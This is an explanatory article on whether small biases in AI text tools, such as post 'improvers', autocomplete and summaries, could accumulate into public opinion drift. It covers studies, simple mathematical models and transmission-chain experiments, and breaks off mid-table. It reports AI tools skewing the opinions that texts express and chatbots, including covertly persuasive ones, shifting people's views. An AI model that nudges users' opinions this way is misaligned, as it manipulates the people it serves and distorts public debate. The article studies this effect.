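# Can small biases in AI text tools add up to a shift in public opinion?

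## What a small bias in an AI text tool is, and what would count as opinion drift

An AI text tool is software that uses a language model to draft, edit, complete, summarise or explain text for a person. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more of it. These tools often change the opinion a text conveys, usually slightly. Researchers disagree about whether these changes can add up to a shift in what a population believes.

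*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple example. Someone who leans towards using AI in schools drafts a short post suggesting that AI could help fit lessons to each student. They press a button labelled "Improve my post", and the platform's language model returns a version that urges readers to embrace AI and predicts a revolution in education for every student. The writer finds this version more engaging and publishes it unchanged. The writer is still on the same side, but the post is more enthusiastic than they were, and everyone else on the platform can use the same button.

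LinkedIn offered a button like this for more than two years and discontinued it in 2026. Chatbots can also draft a whole post from a few bullet points or polish a finished one, and autocomplete proposes the next words while a person is typing. Other tools are for readers. YouTube generates summaries of videos, and X has an "Explain this post" feature in which the language model Grok adds context to another user's post.

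How widely people use these tools depends on what counts as use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion and lists writing among the leading uses. In January 2026, 44% of American adults had ever used AI to revise their own writing, but only 15% did so at least weekly (Fuqua and Townsend, *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*). YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 16% of Americans use AI weekly for any help with writing and 54% never do. Of those who do write with AI, 14% have sent whole messages or documents that it wrote without editing them. More people read AI text than write with it. Six in ten American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

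The share of published text that is AI-assisted varies widely by platform. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites estimates of about 38% of posts on Medium and Quora and under 3% on Reddit. The usage surveys count tasks rather than topics, so they don't show how many of the polished texts concern contested issues.

### Bias, extremity and sameness

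Measuring a shift in opinion first requires a score for the text. Tsirtsis and colleagues used software classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked human readers to rate paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100. The readers did not know that AI had helped with some of the paragraphs. Both methods measure the text's expressed opinion. Held opinion is the view a person gives when asked, and one can change without the other.

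Suppose four people post about AI in schools, and readers score the posts 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour). A tool then shifts each post's score by five points. The effect on the group depends on which way each score moves.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C | Post D | Average | Spread (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 22.4 |
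| Directional bias | 25 | 45 | 65 | 85 | 55 | 22.4 |
| Extremity distortion | 15 | 35 | 65 | 85 | 50 | 26.9 |
| Homogenisation | 25 | 45 | 55 | 75 | 50 | 18.0 |

Directional bias is an average shift towards one side of the issue. In this example, it raises the average from 50 to 55 and leaves the gaps between people unchanged. Extremity distortion makes each text sound further from the middle, on whichever side it started. The average stays at 50, but the spread widens. The table gives the spread as the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Homogenisation makes texts more alike, which in this example narrows the spread without changing the average.

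The post about AI in schools fits directional bias and extremity distortion equally well, because either could make a mild supporter sound like a strong one. Giving the same tool a post from a mild opponent would distinguish them. The tool has a directional bias towards AI in schools if it makes that post milder, and an extremity distortion if it makes the post harsher.

Real tools can also mix the effects. One that pulls every post a fifth of the way towards a score of 70 turns the four scores into 30, 46, 62 and 78, so the average rises by four points while the spread shrinks. Extremity distortion leaves the average unchanged only when the two sides balance. When they don't, a tool that favours neither side can still move the average towards the majority's side. If the posts had started at 40, 60, 70 and 80, pushing each one five points away from the middle would have raised the average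 by 2.5, because three of the four writers were already in favour.

Published findings differ on whether AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues found that it did, and that ratings of how confident the writers sounded varied less. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, people who let a model generate much of an essay on whether money leads to happiness were far more likely to end up neutral. The likeliest explanation is that Röttger's writers stated a position first and the model received it in some form, whereas Abdulhai's participants could give the model just the question, which is easy to answer with "it depends". The second result also rests on 27 heavy users and a single topic.

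Opinion scores measure which side an essay takes, not its reasons, so they can't show whether essays on the same side also make the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human contributions to *New York Times* debates with essays that five leading models wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The models received only the question, which is very different from editing a person's draft. But when they also received a human writer's main argument, biography and tone, their supporting reasons became only somewhat more varied.

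### From one post to a population

Opinion drift means a lasting change in the average opinion held by a population that would not have happened without the tool. If every post on a platform became five points more favorable to AI in schools, but a survey of the same users found their average opinion unchanged, that would not be drift. A change that fades within days doesn't count either, nor does one that news coverage would have produced anyway, so polls before and after can't establish drift without a comparison group. The definition also excludes a population splitting into two hostile camps around an unchanged average, though that may be a worse problem than drift.

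For the keener post to end in opinion drift, five things have to happen:

1. The tool changes the opinion that the text expresses.
2. The writer accepts the change.
3. Somebody's held opinion moves, either the writer's or a reader's.
4. The movement lasts.
5. The changed opinion passes to other people, or returns to a tool as new input.

Political science has a shorter version of this list. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, "receive" and "accept". A message has to reach a person before it can convince them. The list for edited text needs more steps because the text passes through a writer before it reaches the reader, and because accumulation requires the process to repeat.

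A shift can shrink quickly between the AI tool and a reader's lasting opinion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tool moves a text by five points and writers accept the result 60% of the time. Published texts then shift by three points on average. If a reader's own view moves by a tenth of that, the effect is 0.3 points, and if half of that lasts the month, 0.15. One post therefore has almost no effect, but readers see hundreds of them. A hundred posts would move a reader by 15 points if each added its full 0.15, but the total would stay tiny if posts after the first few had no further effect. Much of the disagreement about drift is over which of these is closer to the truth.

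The steps don't always come in order, either. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments in which Cornell University information scientist Mor Naaman and his team had people write short essays with suggestions from a deliberately biased autocomplete. Participants' own views moved towards the AI's side even when they had accepted none of its suggestions. So a tool can shift a person's opinion without changing their text, and a study of finished texts alone would miss that shift.

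No single kind of study covers the whole list. Comparing a text before and after editing tests only whether the tool changes it. Experiments with writers and readers also measure acceptance and immediate shifts in held opinion, and sometimes follow up some weeks later. In a transmission chain, each participant receives the previous participant's output and passes on their own version, so these experiments test what happens to content as it travels, not necessarily what happens to people's beliefs. Mathematical models and simulations can include every step, but researchers have to assume any values that experiments haven't measured. Studies of ordinary use can follow held opinion for weeks, but tracing what participants then pass on to others is much harder.

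When a tool acts on opinions repeatedly, the resulting shift can compound, saturate or wash out. Suppose the one-off bias, which is the average shift when the tool acts once on everybody's starting opinion, is five points. The shift compounds if it grows with each repetition, for example from 5 to 10 to 15. It saturates if it grows and then levels off, for example from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and ever closer to 10, which is still double the one-off bias. It washes out if it fades, or if opposing shifts cancel, so that no lasting change remains. No shift can compound forever on a scale that ends at 100, so the practical question for a shift that keeps growing is where it stops.

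The evidence so far gives little reason to expect biases in different companies' models to cancel out, as they might if one model leaned left, another leaned right, and a population used both. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from different developers. Röttger and colleagues compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT and found no trait on which two of them produced significant distortions in opposite directions.

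### How researchers express the size of an effect

Opinion drift is easiest to picture as points on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports an experiment in which Kamala Harris supporters moved almost four points toward Donald Trump after talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for him.

A shift in points doesn't show how far apart people's opinions were to begin with, so many studies divide the shift by the SD of the opinions. In the table of four posts, a shift of five points is 5 divided by 22.4, or 0.22 SD. On a question where nearly everyone agrees and the SD is only 10, the same shift would be 0.5 SD. The choice of SD matters because a tool that homogenises texts shrinks the spread, and dividing by the smaller, later SD makes the same shift look larger (0.28 instead of 0.22, with the homogenised scores in the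 table).

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report the effect of a single, openly persuasive chatbot conversation in several units. The conversation was about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It moved people by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That scale is four units long, so the shift is about 12 points out of 100. On a question treated as a hypothetical ballot proposal, the shift was 21 percentage points. This figure looks much bigger because a vote has only two outcomes, so a moderate change in opinion is enough to switch the vote of everyone who was already close to switching. Readers of a headline can easily confuse percentage points of support with points on an opinion scale.

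### The dispute

Some researchers worry that small biases could add up because AI text tools are used so often. Röttger and colleagues write that, across billions of requests for writing help, even modest distortions "could accumulate into consequential effects for society". Tsirtsis and colleagues go further, with a model in which a social network amplifies a tool's bias. Naaman told Science News that as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could swing an election. If he is right, an effect too small for most experiments to detect might still matter.

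However, Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot barely changed its users' opinions, largely because the topic seldom came up in ordinary use. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. It applies less to editing tools, because anyone who asks for help with a post about abortion or gun control has already raised the subject. Still, a slightly more enthusiastic post presumably influences people much less than an argument designed to change their minds. The case that small biases add up also relies on simulation for the steps with the least direct evidence, which are whether the change lasts and whether people pass it on. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge this, listing a large user study on a real platform among the work still to be done.

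## Mathematical models of a bias repeated many times

Whether a small bias builds up depends mostly on what happens between one use of a tool and the next. Take someone who polishes a post every day with a tool that leans towards AI in schools. Each use moves the writer's own opinion by half a point on the 100-point scale, and by the next day part of the accumulated shift has faded. Let *d* be the gap between the writer's current opinion and the one they would otherwise hold, *b* the push from each use, and *r* the fraction of the gap that fades between uses. Then:

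*d*(next) = (1 − *r*) × *d* + *b*

If nothing fades between uses, *r* is zero and the pushes add up until the shift reaches the end of the scale, so a push of 0.5 points produces a shift of 50 points after a hundred uses. If anything fades, the shift levels off, because a larger shift loses more points between uses. It stops growing when the loss, *r* × *d*, equals the push, *b*, so *d* = *b*/*r*. The table gives the shift in points for a push of 0.5.

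| Uses | Nothing fades (*r* = 0) | 10% fades (*r* = 0.1) | 50% fades (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 11.0 | 4.51 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 4.97 | 1.00 |
| Limit | none | 5 | 1 |

With 10% fading the limit is 5 points, and the writer gets about 90% of the way there in 22 uses. With 50% fading the limit is 1 point. The amplification factor is the long-run shift divided by the one-off bias *b*. In this recursion it equals 1/*r*, where *r* is the fading rate, so it is ten with 10% fading and two with 50%. The fading rate therefore matters as much as the size of the bias, and it is harder to measure, because a single session is enough to estimate *b* but not *r*.

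How much of a shift fades between uses also depends on how often a person uses the tool. If 10% of a shift fades each day, 52% fades in a week, so someone who uses the tool weekly ends up about one point from their original view, compared with five for a daily user. For the many people who use AI to revise their writing less than once a week, pushes will hardly accumulate unless opinions return very slowly. When a daily user stops, the shift keeps fading at 10% a day, from 5 points to about half a point in 22 days.

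The push can also shrink with each repetition. The previous section described a tool that pulls every post a fifth of the way towards a score of 70. If a writer who started at 50 adopted each polished version as their own view, and the changes didn't fade, their opinion would move to 54, then 57.2, then 59.8, getting ever closer to 70 without passing it. The total shift from a tool like this therefore has a limit even when people never return to their original views.

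The bias does not accumulate if the tool changes only the text. If a writer's own view stays at 50 and each draft starts from that view, the tool shifts the hundredth post by the same amount as the first. In the recursion this is *r* = 1, where the limit *b*/*r* equals *b*, so a five-point bias produces an average shift of five points even over a thousand posts. The bias compounds only if the tool's output affects a later input, through the writer's opinion, a reader's opinion, or a text that someone edits again.

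Suppose each use also moves the writer's opinion by about 2 points in a random direction, four times as much as the bias does. With 10% fading, these random errors leave a typical person 4.6 points above or below where the bias alone would have taken them, so some people end up on the opposite side from the tool. But across 10,000 people the errors largely cancel and typically move the average by less than 0.05 points, while the bias still moves it by 5. A bias that nobody could detect in one person's opinions can therefore dominate the average. The errors cancel this way only if they are independent from person to person. If a language model misreads a piece of slang in the same way for everyone, that error acts as a bias.

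### Attractors

Researchers studied repeated small changes long before language models existed. In the 1990s the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people usually reconstruct a story or a belief rather than copy it exactly. Buskell (2017) explains in *What are cultural attractors?* that a listener combines what they heard with their own knowledge, inferences and interests, and produces a new version. If everyone reconstructed stories in their own way, the versions would change in no consistent direction. But people share many habits of thought, so versions that start out very different tend to become more similar. The points where they cluster are called attractors. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include the standard form of a folktale and a preferred way of cooking a dish.

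An attractor is a statistical pattern rather than a force. Sperber wrote that "it does not physically 'attract' anything", and that researchers still have to find the causes behind the pattern. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) distinguish attraction from random copying error, because attraction makes some altered versions more probable than others. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) write that versions converge because members of a population often share the mechanisms that transform them. A language model with a billion users is such a mechanism, shared by unusually many people. Researchers have measured attractors in language models too.

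Opinions may not end up where a tool's edits point. Buskell shows why with a model from Claidière and Sperber's *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007), in which people smoke between zero and 30 cigarettes a day. Each new cohort of smokers picks older people to imitate, preferring those who smoke ten, but tends to move towards five or 25 while learning. Without the preference for ten-a-day smokers, the population clusters around five and 25. The preference pulls the distribution towards ten, and if it is strong enough most people end up there, although nothing in the learning itself favours that number. Because people also choose which posts to read and share, even a precise measurement of how a tool changes single posts isn't enough to predict where a population will settle.

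Researchers disagree about how these two influences combine. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, argued that when attractors are strong, even a weak preference about whom to copy decides the final outcome. One of their examples is belief about the Moon, on a scale from 0 (a conscious being with goals and moods) to 1 (a big rock). Views in between are hard to keep in mind, so each learner infers a view closer to one end than the view they observed. The simulation began with 200 people whose views were spread evenly across the scale. A learner who observed a view below 0.6 adopted one halfway between that view and 0, and a learner who observed a view above 0.6 adopted one halfway between that view and 1. People were also up to 5% more likely to learn from those with higher scores.

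Within a few rounds, the strong attractors had moved nearly everybody to 0 or 1, with roughly 40% at 1. After that the attractors had no further effect, because someone who learned from a person at 0 stayed at 0. Only the slight preference still changed the balance, increasing the ratio of people at 1 to people at 0 by about 5% each round. That is enough to raise the share at 1 from 40% to 90% in about 53 rounds, and eventually to 100%.

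Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Sperber's version, attraction is probabilistic, so someone who learns from a person at one end will occasionally arrive at the other. In an invented example, if 10% of those who learn from a person at 1 end up at 0, and 2% go the opposite way, attraction alone would leave 17% of the population at 1. Adding the same 5% preference raises the figure to 23%, not 100%, so both influences affect the outcome, as Claidière and Sperber argued. Their version seems closer to edited opinions, since a reader of an enthusiastic post can easily come away sceptical. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes broad agreement that attraction and selective copying can both play a role, and a current debate about their relative importance.

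Henrich and Boyd also modeled unreliable copying, in which there are two ideas, A and B, and learners misread which one another person holds 20% of the time. The share of people who hold A then follows *q*(next) = 0.6 × *q* + 0.2. This is the same recursion as before, with a push of 0.2, a fading rate of 0.4 and a limit of 0.5. A population in which 80% hold A falls to 68%, then 61%, and soon splits evenly. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the idea that seems more common, most of the misreadings cancel. A population that starts out unanimous then loses about 2% per round instead of 20%. Following the majority therefore protects whichever idea is already common. By the same arithmetic, it would resist a slight shared bias while the majority was large and speed up the change once the majority was gone.

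Random mistakes can even help a skill improve. Henrich and Boyd found that when learners copy the most skilled person in their group, varied mistakes help because a few turn out to be improvements, while a shared tendency to fall short of that person holds the skill back. In their formula, if the typical shortfall is five times the measure of how much learners' mistakes vary, a skill improves only in groups of more than about 83 people. If the mistakes vary half as much, with the same shortfall, the group needs more than 12,000 people. Their examples are skills like arrow-making rather than opinions, but the result suggests that homogenisation can be harmful even when a tool has no directional bias.

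### Chains of Bayesian learners

Attraction theory does not specify how strong the pull of a shared expectation will be, but models of iterated learning are more precise. In iterated learning, each person learns from the behaviour of someone who learned in the same way, as children learn a language from adults who learned it as children. Most of the mathematics uses Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with a prior, which is what a learner expects before seeing the evidence.

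*Model 16*, an online tutorial, introduces Bayes' rule with the example of a headache. You think of three possible causes, with priors of 40% for dehydration, 10% for a brain tumour and 50% for indigestion. The probability of a headache is 90% with dehydration, 80% with a tumour and 10% with indigestion. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.36, 0.08 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.49, gives updated beliefs of about 73%, 16% and 10%. Indigestion goes from the most likely cause to the least likely. The rule only describes how people weigh evidence, and they can use it without doing the arithmetic.

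A chain repeats this calculation. Each learner receives data from the previous learner, updates their beliefs, settles on a hypothesis and produces data for the next. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, uses an example with two possible grammars, A and B. Every learner starts with a 60% prior probability for A, and speakers produce a sentence that matches their grammar 95% of the time.

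A learner starts with a 60% belief in grammar A and hears one sentence. If the sentence matches A, the belief rises to 97%. If it matches B, the belief falls to 7%. The learner then chooses a grammar, and one way to do this is to sample, choosing A with a probability equal to the belief in A. Allowing for the 5% of sentences that are misleading, the learner chooses A 92.1% of the time if the teacher used A and 11.8% of the time if the teacher used B. The probability that the next person uses A is therefore 0.118 plus 0.804 times the probability that the current person does. This is again the push-and-return recursion, with a push of 0.118 and a fading rate of 0.196, so the probability approaches 0.118/0.196, or 60%.

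That limit is exactly the prior. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that this holds generally for chains of learners who share a prior and sample from their beliefs. The chain approaches the same limit whether it starts with A or B, and giving each learner more data only slows the change. In this case, repetition gradually removes every influence except the learners' shared expectation, without amplifying that expectation.

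Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed in the same year that learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis can produce a more extreme result. If the prior for A is again 60%, but sentences match the speaker's grammar only 55% of the time, a learner who hears a sentence that matches B still gives A a probability of 55%. A sampler would then choose B almost half the time, but a learner who picks the most probable grammar chooses A whatever they hear, so everyone in the chain after the first person uses A. A prior of 56% would have the same effect. The exaggeration depends on weak evidence. If sentences matched the speaker's grammar 95% of the time, these learners would choose the grammar that matched what they heard, and the chain would use A and B equally often.

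The strength of a bias can therefore be a poor guide to the strength of its effect. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that the two may be unrelated, so a feature found in nearly every language could come from a weak preference among learners. In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) compared a model with an experiment on adults learning an artificial language. They agree that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate, but found that the relationship isn't straightforward. Smith points out that whether people sample or pick the likeliest option is a question for experiments.

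People also rarely learn from only one person. Smith changed the model so that each sentence a learner heard could come from a different speaker, but learners still sampled from their beliefs. The table shows the share of people who eventually used A in populations that began evenly split.

| Prior for A | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 3 sentences | 5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 98% | 99.7% |
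| 60% | 60% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

A preference of 51% to 49% led nearly all learners to the same grammar once they heard three sentences, because Smith's learners have to choose a single grammar and treat everything they hear as evidence for it. If two of the three sentences match A, the evidence favours A by 19 to 1, not 2 to 1, so the more common grammar gains users in every generation. Smith acknowledges that learners who realised their teachers might disagree with each other would probably react less sharply.

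The starting point now also matters. With a prior of 60% and three sentences, A took over only if at least about 45% of people used it at the start. Below that, B won, even though every learner was biased towards A. If opinions spread in a similar way, a slight bias in an AI text tool could decide an issue on which people are evenly divided but have almost no effect on one with a clear majority.

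### When some people listen less than others

The models so far give every learner the same prior, but people's priors differ. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) simulated chains that mixed two kinds of learner. Each learner estimated from ten sentences how often a language follows a grammatical rule. "Weak" learners expected 67% of sentences to follow it but readily changed their minds. "Strong" learners expected 9% and held on to that expectation. Chains of only one kind settled at 67% or 9%, as the 2007 proof predicts. A chain with an equal mixture settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two expectations.

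The 27% comes from how much weight each kind of learner keeps on its prior expectation. In the model, a weak learner's prior counts as much as three sentences and a strong learner's counts as much as 11. After hearing ten sentences, a weak learner still gives its prior 3/13 of the weight, or 23%, and a strong learner gives it 11/21, or 52%. Averaging 67% and 9% with those weights gives 27%. The weak learners' output changed far more, falling from 67% to 36%, while the strong learners' rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

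A small minority can have the same effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule and 5% strongly favoured it, and the population ended up following it almost 80% of the time. When learners picked the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth step.

Counting the same evidence twice can distort a chain, as a strong prior can. Navarro and colleagues imagined a jury of 12 that takes a straw poll by passing around a notepad, with paper so thin that each juror can see the previous juror's vote. The jurors have all heard the same trial and start out 60% sure that the plaintiff should win. But they treat the previous vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time, although it rests on the trial they have already taken into account.

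Bayes' rule gives the probability that a juror's vote differs from the one before:

- After a vote for the defendant, the probability of a vote for the plaintiff is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.143.
- After a vote for the plaintiff, the probability of a vote for the defendant is (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.069.

Switches towards the plaintiff are about twice as likely as switches away. Let *P* be the long-run share of votes for the plaintiff. The chain is in balance when the two kinds of switch are equally common, so *P* × 0.069 = (1 − *P*) × 0.143. *P* is therefore 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.069), or 67%. The jurors began 60% sure and learned nothing new. The most likely result of the straw poll was a unanimous vote for the plaintiff.

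Readers of AI-edited posts could make the same mistake as the jurors with the notepad. If ten friends each post mildly positive views about AI in schools and the same tool makes all ten posts more enthusiastic, the extra enthusiasm comes from one source, but a reader could take it as ten separate opinions.

Navarro and colleagues then mixed these jurors with others who ignored the previous vote and favoured the plaintiff with a probability of only 40%. Half the jury was of each kind. On their own, the two groups would settle at 67% and 40%, an average of 54%. Together they settled at 43%, because the jurors who ignored everybody else stayed at 40% and the rest moved towards them. (The exact figure depends on how far the impressionable jurors trust the previous vote. It matches a trust of 95%, the value that Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2017) gave in an earlier conference paper with the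 same main title. With 90%, the formulas give 45%.)

The same imbalance appeared with real people. Before the 2016 Australian election, 320 participants, including Americans and Australians, guessed who would be prime minister afterwards, with a tip from a knowledgeable but tipsy friend. The four options included John Howard, who had retired, and Gordon Brown, a former prime minister of the United Kingdom. About 60% of the Americans followed the tip, whichever option it named, while the Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the tip. In chains the researchers simulated from these answers, Turnbull became the most common answer even when only 10–20% of the people in a chain were Australian. The stubborn minority improved the result because it knew more than the others, but the mathematics would be the same for a minority that was stubborn and wrong.

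Stubborn learners don't always shift the average. In further simulations, Navarro and colleagues gave every learner a different view and a different level of confidence. Transmission made the learners' views more alike in all six populations, but the average moved noticeably in only one, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and no comparable group held the opposite view. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, lists the effect of mixed biases in real communities as an open question.

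A participant that never updates can therefore outweigh many that do, and a fixed AI text tool partly fits that description. Its language model normally doesn't learn from the posts it edits, so even if a thousand users reject its suggestions, its bias stays the same until the company releases a new version. The model is also part of millions of chains at once, whereas a stubborn juror sits on only one jury. And since models from different developers tend to have similar biases, there may be no equally fixed participant with the opposite bias.

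The comparison fails in other ways. The juror who ignores the previous vote gives the same opinion whatever came before, while an editing tool starts from the user's draft and usually returns something close to it. Writers can reject the result, and many posts never pass through the tool. Companies also replace their models, partly in response to users' reactions, and train the new ones on more recent text, so the tool does update over the years. Asking a chatbot to write a whole post from only a question is closer to the stubborn juror, because the model has no draft to preserve.

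A better comparison for an editing tool is a participant with a slight but constant pull. Suppose a message passes through a chain of edits, half of them, at random, made by people and half by a tool. Each person moves the message's score a tenth of the way towards their own view of 50, and the tool moves it a fifth of the way towards 70. In the long run the average score is about 63. If both pulls were ten times weaker, the average would still be about 63, because only the ratio between the pulls matters. This is probably the best mathematical argument for taking small biases seriously, since a pull too weak to notice in any single edit can still determine most of the outcome. Tsirtsis and colleagues' network model includes a similar competition between a tool's bias and the weight people keep on their original opinions.

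But weaker pulls take much longer. The original chain covers 90% of the distance in about 14 steps, while the weaker one takes about 150. Hardly any post is rewritten 150 times. An opinion might be revised slightly that many times over several years, but the changes would add up only if each one lasted until the next. People's own views also probably pull harder than 1% on subjects they care about.

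### New evidence from the world

In all of these chains, people learn only from one another. That fits rumours better than most political opinions, since people also notice prices, visit hospitals and talk to their children's teachers. Amy Perfors and Danielle Navarro showed in 2014 that a chain behaves differently when learners also respond to the world around them. According to a summary by Navarro and colleagues, the chain then ends up closer to what learners would believe if they combined their prior with evidence from the world, instead of converging to the prior.

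For example, the weak learners from the grammar simulation settle at 67% on their own. If each learner also sees ten real cases for itself, two of which follow the rule, adding those cases to the prior, which has the weight of three sentences, gives a long-run average of 4/13, or 31%. With 100 real cases, 20 of which follow the rule, the average is 21%. The ten sentences from the previous learner affect how long the chain takes to settle but not where it settles, because they only reflect what earlier learners had already seen or assumed.

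A shared bias should therefore shift opinions most where people have little direct experience. A parent whose child uses an AI tutor every evening has evidence about it that polished posts cannot remove, whereas most people know about a distant war or a proposed tariff only from what others write. The correction also depends on the new evidence being independent of the chain. When people check a claim online, the AI summary above the search results may come from a language model with the same bias as the one that edited the claim.

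## Experiments in which people pass information along a chain

Psychologists were running transmission chains decades before anyone worked out the mathematics. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction. One person read a text and wrote it out from memory, then each later person did the same with the previous person's version. The best-known text he used was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, which he gave to British participants.

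The tale lost detail and changed to suit the people retelling it. Save My Exams' *Key Study*, revision notes on the experiment, lists unfamiliar or unpleasant details that dropped out, including a contorted face and something black coming out of a mouth. The ghosts soon disappeared too, although they are in the tale's title. The remaining details took on features of the participants' own culture, according to Dallinger's *Bartlett (1932), stories*, part of the documentation for a program for running online experiments.

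Forgetting can change opinions as well as stories. If people forget the arguments on one side faster than those on the other, a balanced text becomes one-sided even if nobody adds anything.

### A message about a risky chemical

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. They ran 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan, then discussed it for as long as they liked with a second person who hadn't read the articles. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about risk before and after taking part.

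Most of the facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen came up again in the second conversation and only three in the last, all distorted. The participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. Different chains kept different facts: one ended up focusing on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth conversation this had risen to 87%.

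The tone was more consistent. Two coders labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Positive and negative statements both became rarer along the chain, but the positive ones disappeared faster. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the counts, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many negative statements as the first and 11% as many positive ones. If a chain had begun with equal numbers of each, 69% of the opinionated statements would have been negative by the end. An AI tool that summarises articles could create a directional bias without writing anything false, by dropping more statements from one side than from the other.

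Most participants made the message more alarming, but some made it more reassuring. Those who made it more alarming tended to report more worry afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Participants reported their worry after passing the message on, so retelling it may have caused some of their worry.

It is harder to say how far people's own beliefs moved. Their answers changed by an average of 19 points on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100, but this is the average size of the change, whether up or down. It would be the same if half the participants had become 19 points more worried and half 19 points less, with no overall drift. Also, because almost nobody had heard of triclosan, the first questionnaire asked instead about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, so some of the 19 points probably reflect the change of question.

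Moussaïd and colleagues also compared each person's change with the gap between the message they heard and their earlier answer. The two were correlated at 0.55, and people appeared to move about 45% of the way towards the message. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the same earlier answer. Someone who happened to start with a low answer would tend to show both a large gap and a large rise, even if they had ignored the conversation. If the earlier answer, the later answer and the message were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation would still be 0.5. The 45% figure is plausible, since earlier experiments on how people use advice found between 30% and 50%, but these chains add little support for it.

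The paper's claim that opinions become more extreme rests mainly on a simulation, because the real conversations varied too much for a controlled analysis. Simulated listeners shifted their opinions partway towards the message, then added or dropped statements to suit their new view. After 50 retellings the message was nearly always strongly positive or strongly negative, even if it had started out neutral.

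Listeners' beliefs could not become as negative as the messages. Suppose everyone starts with a worry level of 65 out of 100, the average in the simulation that matched the experiment, and moves 45% of the way towards the message they hear. Even if the message becomes entirely negative, a new listener ends up at 65 + 0.45 × 35, or about 81. The shift levels off because each listener arrives with an opinion that the chain has not yet affected. A study that measured only the messages would therefore have overestimated the change in belief.

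### Eight waves of people counting dots

To measure amplification in people, researchers need a bias they can switch on and off. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, used money to create one. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The split was always 48 to 52 or 49 to 51. A correct answer earned 50 points. Some participants also received one point for every dot of a particular colour, whatever they answered. They had nothing to gain from answering wrongly, but the researchers expected them to see more of the colour that paid.

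The first experiment split 2,400 participants into four groups, according to whether they had the colour bonus and whether they worked alone or in a network. Each group contained ten separate networks, which the researchers filled in eight waves of eight people. From the second wave on, people in the network groups saw how many of the previous eight had chosen each colour, then judged the same question themselves. People in the other groups saw only the dots.

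People without a colour bonus had no reason to prefer either colour, so the researchers gave each of them an arbitrary "favoured" colour for comparison. They chose it 52.6% of the time alone and 51.2% in a network. People with the bonus chose their favoured colour 56.2% of the time alone and 61.8% in a network. The network therefore almost doubled the bias relative to an even split, from 6.2 to 11.8 points, and nearly tripled it relative to the groups without a bonus, from 3.6 to 10.6 points.

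The table includes two later experiments, which tested a remedy.

| Experiment | Group | Chose favoured colour | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No colour bonus, alone | 52.6% | 60.4% |
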